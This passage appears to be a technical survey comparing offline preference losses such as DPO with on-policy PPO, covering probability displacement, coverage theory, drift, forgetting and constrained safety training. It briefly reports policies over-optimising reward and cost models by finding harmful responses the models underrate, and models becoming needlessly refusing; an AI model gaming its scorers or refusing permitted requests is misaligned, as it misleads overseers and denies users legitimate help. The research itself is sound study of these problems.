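A high score predicts that the preferred response will lose probability. To test this, the team trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the score range. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in low-scoring groups. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict the losses.

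The most worrying result came from safety training, in which the team had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt and used DPO to favour refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were already refusals. Training reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, with a similar drop on held-out prompts. Training on the model's own initial responses was not enough to prevent this. PPO would have sampled the harmful answers as they became common, and a competent reward model would have given them low scores.

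Adding a likelihood term to DPO prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised the refusal rate further. The near misses that Xu and colleagues chose for translation may be prone to displacement too, which would help explain why their likelihood term was so important.

Later work broadly supports this account. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies attribute displacement to pairs of similar responses, although they measure similarity differently. It also links displacement to DPO's tendency to worsen performance in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct and any probability they lose is likely to go to wrong ones. Displacement also tends to persist once it starts. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026), 99.99% of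 the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first pass of a DPO run lost more in the second. With SquaredPO, the paper's alternative loss, the figure was 10.91%.

A likelihood term is a good remedy only if the preferred responses are worth imitating. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) had human corrections of an older translation system's output, but most of these corrections were worse than what their current model wrote. They argue that the likelihood term in contrastive preference optimisation would be harmful here, though they did not test that method. Their loss lowers the probability of both responses and adds a penalty if the starting model's own translation becomes less likely. An offline loss can thus protect a response outside the pair, but only the one that the developers recorded.

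### What the data must cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* how much the dataset must cover for each approach to work. They assume that the reference model generated the dataset's responses. *Global coverage* means that no policy under consideration makes any response more than $C_{\text{glo}}$ times as likely as the reference model does. *Local coverage* requires such a limit, $C_\varepsilon$, only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most $\varepsilon$.

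Let $J$ be the shared objective, reward minus the KL penalty, and $\pi^*$ the policy that maximises it. The two guarantees are

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{DPO}})=O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{DPO}}}\big),\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})=O\big(C_{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}}\big).$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{DPO}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ are the mean squared errors of DPO's implicit reward and of the reward model on the reference model's responses. Either reward may be much less accurate on the responses the trained policy favours, and the coverage constant limits how much the error can grow. RLHF penalises divergence on the policy's own responses, which keeps the policy within a certain distance of the reference model. The data therefore need to cover only policies within that distance. Since $C_\varepsilon$ is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$, RLHF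 has the better guarantee if the two errors are equal.

Without global coverage, DPO is not guaranteed to stay close to the reference model. The proof uses three responses, the third of which has zero probability under the reference model. Suppose DPO's implicit reward is 0.01 too low for each of the other two. At $\beta=0.1$, each then has only $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90.5%, of its optimal probability. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third response, which makes the KL divergence from the reference model infinite.

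A real language model gives every response some probability, so coverage never fails this completely. The constants can still be enormous. If the reference model gives a response a log-probability of −200, $C_{\text{glo}}$ could be as large as $e^{200}$. Song and colleagues acknowledge that $C_\varepsilon$ can also be very large. Their worst-case result shows that a bad policy can fit the data well, but training may still avoid that policy.

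Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, reach a more favourable conclusion for a broad family of offline losses. Their theorem requires the data to cover only the policy that training aims for, but it assumes that all log-probabilities stay within fixed limits, which excludes the infinite divergence in the counterexample. In a summarisation experiment, they also found that removing the reference model from the loss made the policy slightly but consistently worse, whereas Xu and colleagues had found no such decline in translation.

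### The penalty in PPO is soft too

PPO's advantage is smaller than the theorem may suggest, because a high enough reward can outweigh its KL penalty. The guarantee for RLHF assumes that the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The optimal policy must do at least as well on the shared objective as the reference model, so its penalty cannot exceed its gain in reward, which is at most $2R'$. This gives

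$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the limit is 20. A policy could stay within this limit even if all its responses came from a set that makes up only two in a billion of the reference model's outputs. Song and colleagues point out that if the scores were unbounded, RLHF could fail in the same way as DPO. In practice, developers often clip or normalise the scores.

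In the three-response example, suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, but overrates C. Without a penalty, the drifted policy has a higher average reward than the close one if C scores above 0.90. A penalty with $\beta=0.1$ raises this threshold only to 1.08. A modest error in the reward model is therefore enough to make the drifted policy score higher on PPO's objective.

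With PPO, developers can respond directly by changing $\beta$. At $\beta=1$, C would have to score above 2.7. In DPO, no value of $\beta$ separates the two policies, because $\beta$ affects the loss only through the ratio of A to B. Developers can measure an offline policy's drift by sampling from it, but to reduce the drift they have to change the data, the loss or the length of training.

### How far do policies drift in practice?

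*REBEL* (2024) compares drift on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, using Pythia models of two sizes. Its "iterative DPO" is a form of online DPO. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Model size | Method | Reward model score | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 0.10 | 29.6 |
| 1.4B | Iterative DPO | 1.73 | 29.7 |
| 1.4B | PPO | 1.74 | 29.3 |
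| 2.8B | DPO | 2.40 | 64.3 |
| 2.8B | Iterative DPO | 2.37 | 28.1 |
| 2.8B | PPO | 2.37 | 27.2 |

With the larger model, offline DPO drifted more than twice as far from the reference model as PPO did, for about the same reward. With the smaller model, the two drifted equally far, but offline DPO earned much less reward. Iterative DPO was close to PPO at both sizes, which suggests that training on fresh responses mattered more than the choice between the DPO loss and PPO. However, iterative DPO also trained on labels from the reward model that produced the scores in the table, while offline DPO used the dataset's own preference labels.

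Song and colleagues tested the penalty more directly. Their method, HyPO, uses the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated on fresh responses from the model. These responses need no scores, so HyPO needs no reward model. On TL;DR, HyPO reduced the KL divergence relative to DPO from 44.9 to 27.1 for the 1.4B model and from 69.0 to 49.0 for the 2.8B model. This reduction is expected because the loss penalises divergence, but the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human ones also rose, by about 4 and 6 percentage points. On-policy regularisation can therefore help even when the preference data are offline. However, the size of the drift depends heavily on training settings. For DPO on the 1.4B model, the two papers report divergences of 44.9 and 29.6.

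### Forgetting

Drift matters partly because training on one task can damage a model's other abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Most experiments compare on-policy reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, but Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) also tested SimPO, an offline preference loss, in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions. GRPO and a simpler on-policy method that learned only from correct answers retained more of the model's earlier abilities than supervised training or SimPO did. Both on-policy methods also drifted less for the same accuracy on the new task, even without a KL penalty. SimPO's rejected answers came from another model, so the result may not apply to DPO on a model's own responses.

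The team's explanation is that on-policy training reweights responses the model already writes. Suppose A and C in the three-response example are both correct and B is wrong. Sampling from the reference model and keeping only correct responses gives A a probability of 0.82 and C 0.18, in the same ratio as in the reference model. The KL divergence is 0.60, the lowest possible for a policy that never writes B. A policy trained on a dataset containing only C would also always be correct, but its divergence would be 2.30.

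In these experiments, the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models. When the researchers gave the classifier labels chosen to minimise the divergence, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that supervised training on answers from a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model.

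In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested why on-policy training causes less forgetting. They trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on each of three tasks. Supervised training on a larger model's answers lowered average accuracy on other tasks by 28 to 39 percentage points, while GRPO lowered it by at most 3.4. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. Supervised training on the initial model's own correct answers still caused severe forgetting, but having the model generate new answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of it. Semi-online training may therefore prevent much of the forgetting with less compute than fully on-policy training.

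KL divergence does not always predict how much a model forgets. Chen and colleagues found exceptions, and *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier ability than a supervised one despite drifting further from the reference model.

There is less evidence on offline preference training. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of large models, describes DPO as much more resistant to forgetting than plain supervised training. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studies a length-normalised DPO loss with a likelihood term. The term largely stopped preferred responses from losing probability, but performance on tasks outside the training data still fell. This fits the theory in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026). In its simple model of one old and one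 new behaviour, maximising likelihood eventually eliminates the old behaviour unless the training data include examples of it. None of these results compares DPO with PPO, so the case that DPO forgets more rests mainly on the SimPO experiment and the measurements of drift.

On-policy training does not prevent forgetting altogether. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five tasks in sequence and measured its average accuracy on them:

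| Method | Just after training on each task | After all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO, a relative of GRPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |

The on-policy methods forgot less than supervised training, but they still forgot a good deal. The KL penalty reduced forgetting here, though Luo and colleagues found no consistent benefit across three model sizes. They attribute this to the penalty comparing the policy with the reference model only on prompts from the current task, while forgetting depends on how the policy changes on prompts from earlier tasks. PPO's usual penalty has the same limitation because it covers any response the policy starts to generate, but only to prompts in the training set. Luo and colleagues instead penalised changes to the parameters that had moved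 most during earlier tasks. Their method, continual policy optimisation (also abbreviated CPO), reached a final accuracy of 67.3%.

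## Limits on harm and other costs

Constrained fine-tuning maximises reward while keeping the average of a cost score, such as harmfulness, below a threshold $d$. Most methods multiply the cost by a weight, called the Lagrange multiplier, and subtract the result from the reward. In on-policy training, developers can adjust this weight by measuring the cost of what the policy currently writes. Purely offline training doesn't sample from the current policy, so they have to calculate the weight beforehand or choose it by hand.

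### A price on cost

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the combined objective as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-\lambda\,(c(x,y)-d)\big],$$

where $\lambda\ge 0$ is the multiplier. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty as well.

Suppose response A has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while response B has a reward of 2 and a cost of 0. If we leave out $\lambda d$, which is the same for both, A scores $3-2\lambda$ and B scores 2. A ranks higher at $\lambda=0.2$, where it scores 2.6, but B ranks higher at $\lambda=1$, where A scores 1. The order switches at $\lambda=0.5$.

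With a KL penalty, the policy shifts gradually from one response to the other. The table assumes that the reference model writes A and B equally often and that $\beta=0.1$:

| $\lambda$ | Score of A | Score of B | How often the best policy writes A | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.60 | 2 | 99.8% | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.555 | 1.89 | 2 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.80 | 2 | 12% | 0.24 |
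| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | under 0.01% | 0.00 |

If the limit on the average cost is 0.5, the right multiplier $\lambda$ is about 0.555. Lowering it to 0.5 doubles the average cost, and raising it to 0.6 halves the cost but gives up reward unnecessarily. Developers therefore prefer to adjust $\lambda$ during training, raising it when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it, though never below zero, when the cost is under the limit. Even at the right value, the policy produces the costly response a quarter of the time.

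A limit on cost also needs a zero point, which pairwise labels cannot supply. Adding a constant to every cost leaves all the comparisons unchanged but can turn a policy that meets the limit into one that breaks it. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, make the same point about minimum rewards. Labels that record whether an individual response is safe can set the zero point. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, assume that a person calls a response with cost $c$ unsafe with probability $\sigma(c)$, so a response with zero cost has an even chance of being called unsafe.

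### Safe RLHF

In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues run PPO against both a reward model and a cost model, with a separate advantage for each. The algorithm subtracts the cost advantage, weighted by a multiplier $\lambda$, from the reward advantage and divides the result by $1+\lambda$ so that the updates don't grow with $\lambda$. It also subtracts half of the KL penalty from the reward and adds the other half to the cost, so after the division the penalty has the same weight whatever the value of $\lambda$.

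The algorithm alternates between updating the policy and the multiplier. It estimates how far the policy is from the limit using a moving average of the cost model's scores on recent responses. The average smooths out noise between batches but lags when the policy changes quickly.

Du and colleagues report that Beaver-v3, a model trained with Safe RLHF, used an initial multiplier of 1 and a cost limit of −3. If $\sigma(c)$ is the probability that a response with cost $c$ is judged unsafe, a response at this limit has about a 5% chance of being judged unsafe. Such a strict limit leaves some room for errors in the cost model. The training used eight 80 GB GPUs, whereas most of Du and colleagues' offline runs fitted on one 96 GB GPU.

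### Oscillation and the final policy

Adjusting the penalty weight $\lambda$ can make training unstable. While the average cost is above the limit, $\lambda$ keeps rising, and by the time the cost has fallen to the limit, $\lambda$ is too high. The policy becomes overcautious, $\lambda$ falls, and the cost climbs again. Standard theory guarantees only that the average over all the policies in a run approaches the solution, but developers deploy the last policy, which may be at any point in this cycle.

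Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) analyse this problem in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. In the simplest case, with no KL penalty and a purely linear trade-off, each update multiplies the distance from the solution by slightly more than 1, so the policy and the multiplier spiral outwards. A KL penalty dampens the spiral but may not stop it. Their toy problem has one prompt and two responses, a limit of 30% on the more rewarding response, and $\beta=0.05$. With step sizes of 0.6, the ordinary method never settles. However, if the policy and the multiplier update simultaneously, a linear approximation near the solution suggests that the method would settle with both step sizes below about 0.24.

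Their remedy, the optimistic method, extrapolates from the last two measurements. If the average cost was 1.0 above the limit and is now 0.6 above it, the method updates the multiplier as if the excess were $2\times0.6-1.0=0.2$. The multiplier's growth therefore slows before the cost reaches the limit. Li and colleagues prove that the final policy and multiplier converge to the solution when the algorithm can choose any distribution over responses. The proof assumes bounded rewards, a reference model that gives every response some minimum probability, and at least one policy that stays strictly within the limit. For a neural network, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on errors in the updates.

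The experiment used PPO on Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model, and applied the extrapolation only to the multiplier. The optimistic version met the limit with competitive rewards, while the ordinary version became less safe. But the step sizes were deliberately large to make the ordinary version unstable. The policy's learning rate was about five times the value listed for Beaver-v3, and the multiplier's was about twelve times. The result is good evidence that extrapolation tolerates large steps, but it doesn't show an advantage over a well-tuned ordinary run.

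### CGPO: judges instead of a multiplier

Constrained generative policy optimisation (CGPO), a method from Meta, avoids the multiplier. In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) have the current policy write several responses to each prompt, then apply pass-or-fail judges. Some judges are programs that check a mathematical answer or run unit tests on code. Others are language models that check for unsafe content, factual errors or needless refusals. A response that fails any of the judges for its task counts as a violation, and the stated aim is to have no violations.

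The team uses this verdict in three ways. The policy-gradient version gives a violating response a reward of zero and a passing response a reward of $\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,\bar y))$, where $\bar y$ is a baseline answer to the same prompt. A passing response's reward is always positive, so if a judge fails A in the earlier example, B would beat it however high A's score from the reward model. The online DPO version pairs the best passing response with the worst violating one. The reward-ranking version imitates only the best passing response. Each kind of task has its own judges and reward model, so the developers do not need one set of weights that suits both a coding question and a request for bomb-making instructions.

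The team started from Llama 3.0 70B and compared the three versions with PPO and offline DPO:

| Method | Unsafe answers to adversarial prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 2% | 17% | 16.3 |
| PPO | 3% | 12% | 24.8 |
| CGPO, policy gradient | 5% | 4% | 25.9 |
| CGPO, reward ranking | 2% | 12% | 43.2 |
| CGPO, online DPO | 1% | 24% | 18.1 |

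The trade-off between harm and refusal remains without a multiplier. The version with the fewest needless refusals gave the most unsafe answers, and the one that refused most often gave the fewest. The reward-ranking version did best overall, matching or beating PPO and DPO on all three measures.

The judges had a clearer effect on coding. With no worked examples in the prompt, PPO's accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell from 15% at the start of on-policy training to 0.6%. The policy-gradient version of CGPO reached 76%, but without its judges, its accuracy also fell sharply after about 180 updates. This ablation is the paper's best evidence that the constraints themselves prevent over-optimisation. The comparison with PPO is less direct because PPO also used a single merged reward model for all tasks.

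### Constrained DPO and the missing labels

Applying DPO to this problem requires labels showing which of two responses has the higher value of $r-\lambda c$, but judges have recorded only which is more helpful and which is more harmful.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, generate these labels with a reward model and a cost model trained beforehand. For each value of $\lambda$, they build a new preference dataset from the combined scores and run DPO on it. In the earlier example, the Bradley-Terry model prefers A with a probability of 65% at $\lambda=0.2$ but only 27% at $\lambda=1$. Their method, constrained DPO, then adjusts $\lambda$ by dual gradient descent, using the gap between the policy's average cost and the limit. Measuring this gap directly requires new responses from the policy DPO has just trained, although only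 for scoring, so the search for $\lambda$ is not necessarily offline even though each DPO run is.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits constrained DPO with explicit safety guarantees, whereas Du and colleagues list no guarantee for the policy it produces. The two are compatible if the survey means that the method optimises an explicit safety constraint, which is weaker than a proof that the trained policy satisfies it.

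Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, find the multiplier before they train the policy. The best policy for any given $\lambda$ has a known formula, as in the derivation of DPO, and substituting it into the objective leaves a function of $\lambda$ alone:

$$g(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta}\Big]+\lambda d.$$

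This function is convex and reaches its minimum at the right multiplier, about 0.555 in the example. Developers can estimate it using only responses from the reference model, which they can generate and score once.

Because of the exponential, a few rare responses can determine the estimate. At $\beta=0.1$, a response with a combined score 1 point higher counts about 22,000 times as much. Li and colleagues also object that a neural network may not reach the ideal policy, for which the multiplier is correct.

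### Primal-dual DPO

Du and colleagues need neither a reward model nor a cost model for their basic version. They first run ordinary DPO on the helpfulness labels, which gives a helpful model $\pi_{\text{help}}$. They then train a second model on the harmfulness labels. Writing $y_s$ for the safer response and $y_u$ for the more harmful one, the second loss simplifies to

$$\mathcal L=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{help}}(y_s\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_u\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{help}}(y_u\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

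The original reference model appears four times in the printed loss but cancels, leaving the DPO loss on harmfulness labels with the helpful model as the reference. With $\beta=0.1$, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 4 lowers the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.025, so the policy can move further from the helpful model to become safer.

In theory, the algorithm updates the multiplier $\lambda$ after each round of training by sampling responses from the policy and asking people several times whether each one is safe. Because this is expensive, the experiments either kept $\lambda$ fixed (at 1, 2, 3 or 4) or used an existing cost model in place of people. The version that updated $\lambda$ started from the model trained with $\lambda=2$ and took only 20 more steps.

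The guarantee is that the shortfall in the objective and the excess cost both approach zero with enough data, iterations and safety verdicts. It assumes Bradley-Terry labels, a policy that stays strictly within the limit, and datasets that cover the responses that the best policy and the trained policies tend to write. These assumptions are demanding for text. The analysis treats each prompt-response pair as unrelated to the others, so the bound grows with the number of possible responses and is meaningless at realistic lengths. The guarantee also applies to a policy chosen at random from all the rounds, the weakness that Li and colleagues address.

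In one experiment, Du and colleagues trained the helpful model on only 1% of about 27,000 helpfulness pairs. The final model's reward fell from 0.14 to −0.69, and its harmlessness score rose from 10.6 to 12.1. A few hundred pairs were still enough for most of the benefit in this setting.

### SafeDPO

*SafeDPO*, by Kim, Kim and colleagues, uses no multiplier, reward model, cost model or sampling, but it needs safety labels and one additional setting. If the more helpful response in a pair is unsafe and the other is safe, the method swaps their preference labels before training with a modified DPO loss. It aims to avoid unsafe responses altogether, not just to limit average harm. Kim and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, their objective has the same optimum as this strict version of the problem. They report nearly 100% safety in their tests, but with more conservative answers.

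### Several preference sources and a fixed dataset

Latham and Moharrami solve a version of the problem in which two groups of people compare the same responses. They aim to maximise reward for one group while guaranteeing a minimum average reward for the other. Reversing the sign of the second reward turns the minimum into a cost limit, so the same method can balance helpfulness and safety.

One method fits a separate reward model to each group's labels, then finds $\lambda$ from a convex function like the one in one-shot alignment. It needs no new responses because the fitted rewards and the reference model's probabilities determine the best policy for each $\lambda$. This step assumes that probabilities can be summed over every possible response, which is feasible for a short list of candidates but not for open-ended text.

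The bound on the violation has two parts, the largest error in the second reward model and a term that shrinks as the search for $\lambda$ continues. A cautious variant raises the required minimum by the size of that error, so the resulting policy meets the true requirement with high probability. If the algorithm finds no policy that meets the raised minimum, it stops and reports this. The guarantee assumes that rewards are linear in known features of the text, that the comparisons are varied enough to identify them, and that the reference model gives every response some probability. Latham and Moharrami warn that this last condition does not ensure good coverage, because a response with a tiny probability may hardly appear in the data. The guarantee also covers only the average over a fixed set of prompts.

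Their test used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with about 74,000 training examples and separate labels for helpfulness and safety. It maximised safety subject to a minimum for helpfulness, the reverse of the usual arrangement. On the training data, the average safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60 and the shortfall in helpfulness fell from 0.24 to almost zero. On the test data there was no shortfall. But the test only reweighted two existing responses to each prompt and did not train a language model.

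### On-policy and offline methods side by side

Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2025) compared MidPO, their offline method, with Safe RLHF, DPO and MODPO, which adds a safety margin to the DPO loss. All of them started from Alpaca-7B. MidPO uses DPO to train two sets of added weights, one for safety and one for helpfulness, and also trains a small network that controls how much each contributes. A reward model and a cost model supply the margins, but MidPO trains only on existing responses.

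The team used test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and from two collections of harmful requests, Do-Not-Answer and WildGuardMix. The figures are win rates against the original Alpaca-7B, averaged here over the three datasets:

| Method | Safety, GPT-4o | Safety, cost model | Helpfulness, GPT-4o | Helpfulness, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on safety labels | 71.6% | 81.8% | 47.9% | 35.1% |
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 44.3% | 53.6% | 52.9% | 53.7% |
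| MODPO | 57.4% | 67.6% | 51.5% | 52.4% |
| Safe RLHF | 74.4% | 83.9% | 54.6% | 48.1% |
| MidPO | 80.8% | 91.5% | 61.9% | 64.3% |

Safe RLHF was safer and considerably more helpful than DPO trained on safety labels, so its on-policy training with a cost limit achieved a better balance than optimising safety alone. MidPO, which trains offline, beat this particular Safe RLHF model on every measure, but the two methods differ in more than the source of their training responses. One difference is that MidPO can weigh safety and helpfulness differently for each prompt, which improved its results. On Do-Not-Answer, fixing the share of each set of weights at one half lowered the safety win rate by 19 points and the helpfulness win rate by 14.

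Du and colleagues found the opposite order on PKU-SafeRLHF, where Beaver-v3 scored better than all their offline models in evaluations by learned reward and cost models and by GPT-4. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, primal-dual DPO scored better than Beaver-v3 in the evaluation by learned models.

Their results for the adaptive multiplier are harder to interpret. They say it greatly improved on the model with $\lambda=2$, but in their test of different cost limits, it scored −3.0 for harmlessness and −10.0 for helpfulness at the limit they chose. The model with a fixed $\lambda$ of 3 scored 10.6 and 0.1 on the same scales. The adaptive version was also extremely sensitive to the exact limit, since loosening it from 1.495 to 1.6 raised helpfulness to 1.7.

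The evidence therefore does not show that either kind of training is better at meeting a limit on harm. The on-policy method adjusts the multiplier more directly, while the offline methods need less compute and sometimes match or exceed its scores.

### Learned costs and other judgements

A policy that satisfies the limit during training satisfies it only according to the cost model. PPO can over-optimise a cost model just as it can a reward model, by finding harmful responses that the model underrates. In Safe RLHF, this error lowers the measured cost, which in turn lowers the multiplier, and nothing in the training loop signals a problem. Human judgements of fresh responses, as in the theoretical version of primal-dual DPO, would reveal the error.

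Many of the reported improvements are measured by learned scores. *BeaverTails* (2023) describes an early Safe RLHF run on Alpaca-7B that reduced costs, as measured by a fixed cost model, on prompts designed to provoke harm. Li and colleagues also used learned reward and cost models to evaluate their optimistic method. Du and colleagues scored their models with a different cost model from the one that adjusted $\lambda$. This is a somewhat stronger test, but both cost models come from the Safe RLHF project and may share errors. In the adaptive run, the average cost under the second model was 3.0, about twice the limit of 1.495, although the two scales may not match. Latham and Moharrami say that their learned scores don't establish that the policy actually meets the requirement.

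In the MidPO comparison, every method's safety win rate is about 10 points higher when scored by the cost model than by GPT-4o. This gap is not good evidence of over-optimisation, because it also appears for DPO trained only on helpfulness. Ties count as losses, and GPT-4o's scores probably tie more often than the cost model's, which would lower the win rates based on them. The results for Safe RLHF are more informative, because it is more helpful than Alpaca-7B by GPT-4o's scores, with a win rate of 54.6%, but slightly less helpful by the reward model's. MidPO was trained with the same reward and cost models that scored it, so its lead under GPT-4o, 6 points for safety and 7 for helpfulness, is the fairer measure. Qi, Lyu and colleagues report that human evaluators also preferred MidPO.

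GPT-4o and similar judges also have weaknesses. Du and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to rate safer models as more helpful too, probably because most of the test questions were sensitive. Helpfulness on harmful requests is also a poor guide to helpfulness in ordinary use. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a model can count as safe by refusing to answer, which makes it unhelpful. In one of the MidPO examples, a user asks how to make his wife explode with laughter, and the Safe RLHF model replies that he can't. Tests like the one in the CGPO experiments can detect needless refusals by using harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The CGPO test still relied on a trained classifier to recognise refusals, and a fine-tuned language model had already judged needless refusals during training.

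### Harm on individual prompts

Even when the cost model is accurate, an average cost can hide serious violations. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes two recent alternatives. HC-RLHF requires a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, set a limit with its own multiplier for each training example. They applied this to supervised fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The model had to refuse every unsafe prompt with at least a minimum probability and keep refusals of safe prompts below a maximum, while staying close to a helpful but unsafe reference model. On test prompts, the average violation among the worst 5% was 0.09, compared with 0.31 under a limit on the average. The model refused all the unsafe prompts, and its length-controlled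 win rate on AlpacaEval fell by 5%, compared with 9% at the same refusal rate under a limit on the average.

On prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a cost model rated 96% of this model's responses harmless, compared with 78% for a strict average limit and 45–47% for SafeDPO. The 78% figure varied widely between runs. The SafeDPO result is far below the nearly 100% that Kim and colleagues report. Du and colleagues also obtained much weaker results with SafeDPO than with their own method, but they skipped the preliminary supervised fine-tuning on preference data that Kim and colleagues describe.

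## Changing the goal of training

Developers often change what they want from a model after training it. They may want a different balance between brevity and detail, a new format rule, or a limit on harm. In PPO, the scoring function defines the goal, and developers can edit that function without preparing new responses because the policy generates them during training. In DPO, the labels define the goal, so changing it usually requires new labels and sometimes new responses.

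| Change | With a live reward model | With an offline loss |
|---|---|---|
| New balance between two qualities | Change the weights on the two scores | Recompute the labels, if each response has a stored score for each quality |
| New idea of quality | Swap in another reward model | Relabel every pair |
| Rule that a program can check | Add the result to the score | Relabel the pairs or add a margin to the loss |
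| Correction partway through | Update the reward model during the run | Build a new dataset and train another round |

When the goal changes, the policy needs more training with either method. With PPO, the value model also needs retraining, because it learned to predict the old scores. DPO can be faster if the developer can relabel the preference pairs automatically, since its runs are so much shorter that several could finish before one PPO run ends.

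### Adding a length limit to a summariser

Suppose a company has trained a summariser on pairs labelled for accuracy and clarity, and now wants to limit summaries to 50 words. With a live reward model, it can subtract 2 from the score of any summary over the limit. A 70-word summary that scores 3 would drop to 1, but still beat a 45-word one that scores 0.5. Giving every overlong summary the same low score removes this trade-off, but can leave the policy with little to learn from. If only 5% of its summaries meet the limit, about 66% of groups of eight will contain only overlong summaries, and groups with equal scores provide no learning signal for GRPO.

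Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) tested a similar choice in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They used GRPO to train a small Qwen model on requests with two format rules, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each rule the response obeyed, and the other gave a full point only for obeying both. When one rule was much easier at the start, the half points could lead the policy to learn only that rule, while the stricter reward could teach it both. In other cases the stricter reward failed and the half points worked. The company may therefore have to try both designs, which only requires changing the formula and doing another run.

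A program should also count the words, rather than leaving the reward model to detect them. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Only one of the four responses to each prompt followed the instruction. The reward model with the best overall score on the benchmark picked that response 66% of the time, and many other leading models did so only about 40% of the time.

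For the offline route, suppose 30% of the stored summaries meet the length limit, independently of each other. In 9% of the pairs, both summaries are short enough, and the company can keep the existing labels. In 42%, only one is short enough, and it becomes the preferred response even if the judges chose the other, much as SafeDPO swaps labels for safety. In the remaining 49%, both are too long. Preferring the shorter one would reward brevity without giving the policy an example of an acceptable summary, so the company has to drop these pairs or collect new responses.

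It could also keep the labels and put the penalty into the loss. If $c(y)$ is 2 for an overlong summary and 0 otherwise, repeating the DPO derivation with the reward $r-c$ gives

$$\mathcal L=-\,\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+c(y_w)-c(y_l)\right)\right].$$

The pair's initial weight falls from 0.5 to 0.12 when the judges preferred an overlong summary to a short one, and rises to 0.88 when they preferred the short one. Training on a pair where they preferred the long summary therefore still pushes the model towards it, but more weakly. The push favours short summaries only on average over many similar pairs. If judges choose the long summary 73% of the time, the average push is 0.09 towards long summaries and 0.24 towards short ones. The penalty cancels on pairs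 where both summaries are too long.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested a version of DPO that penalises length in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. On Reddit summaries, it had higher length-corrected win rates than ordinary DPO. However, it did worse at low KL divergence, and quality still fell when the policy drifted too far.

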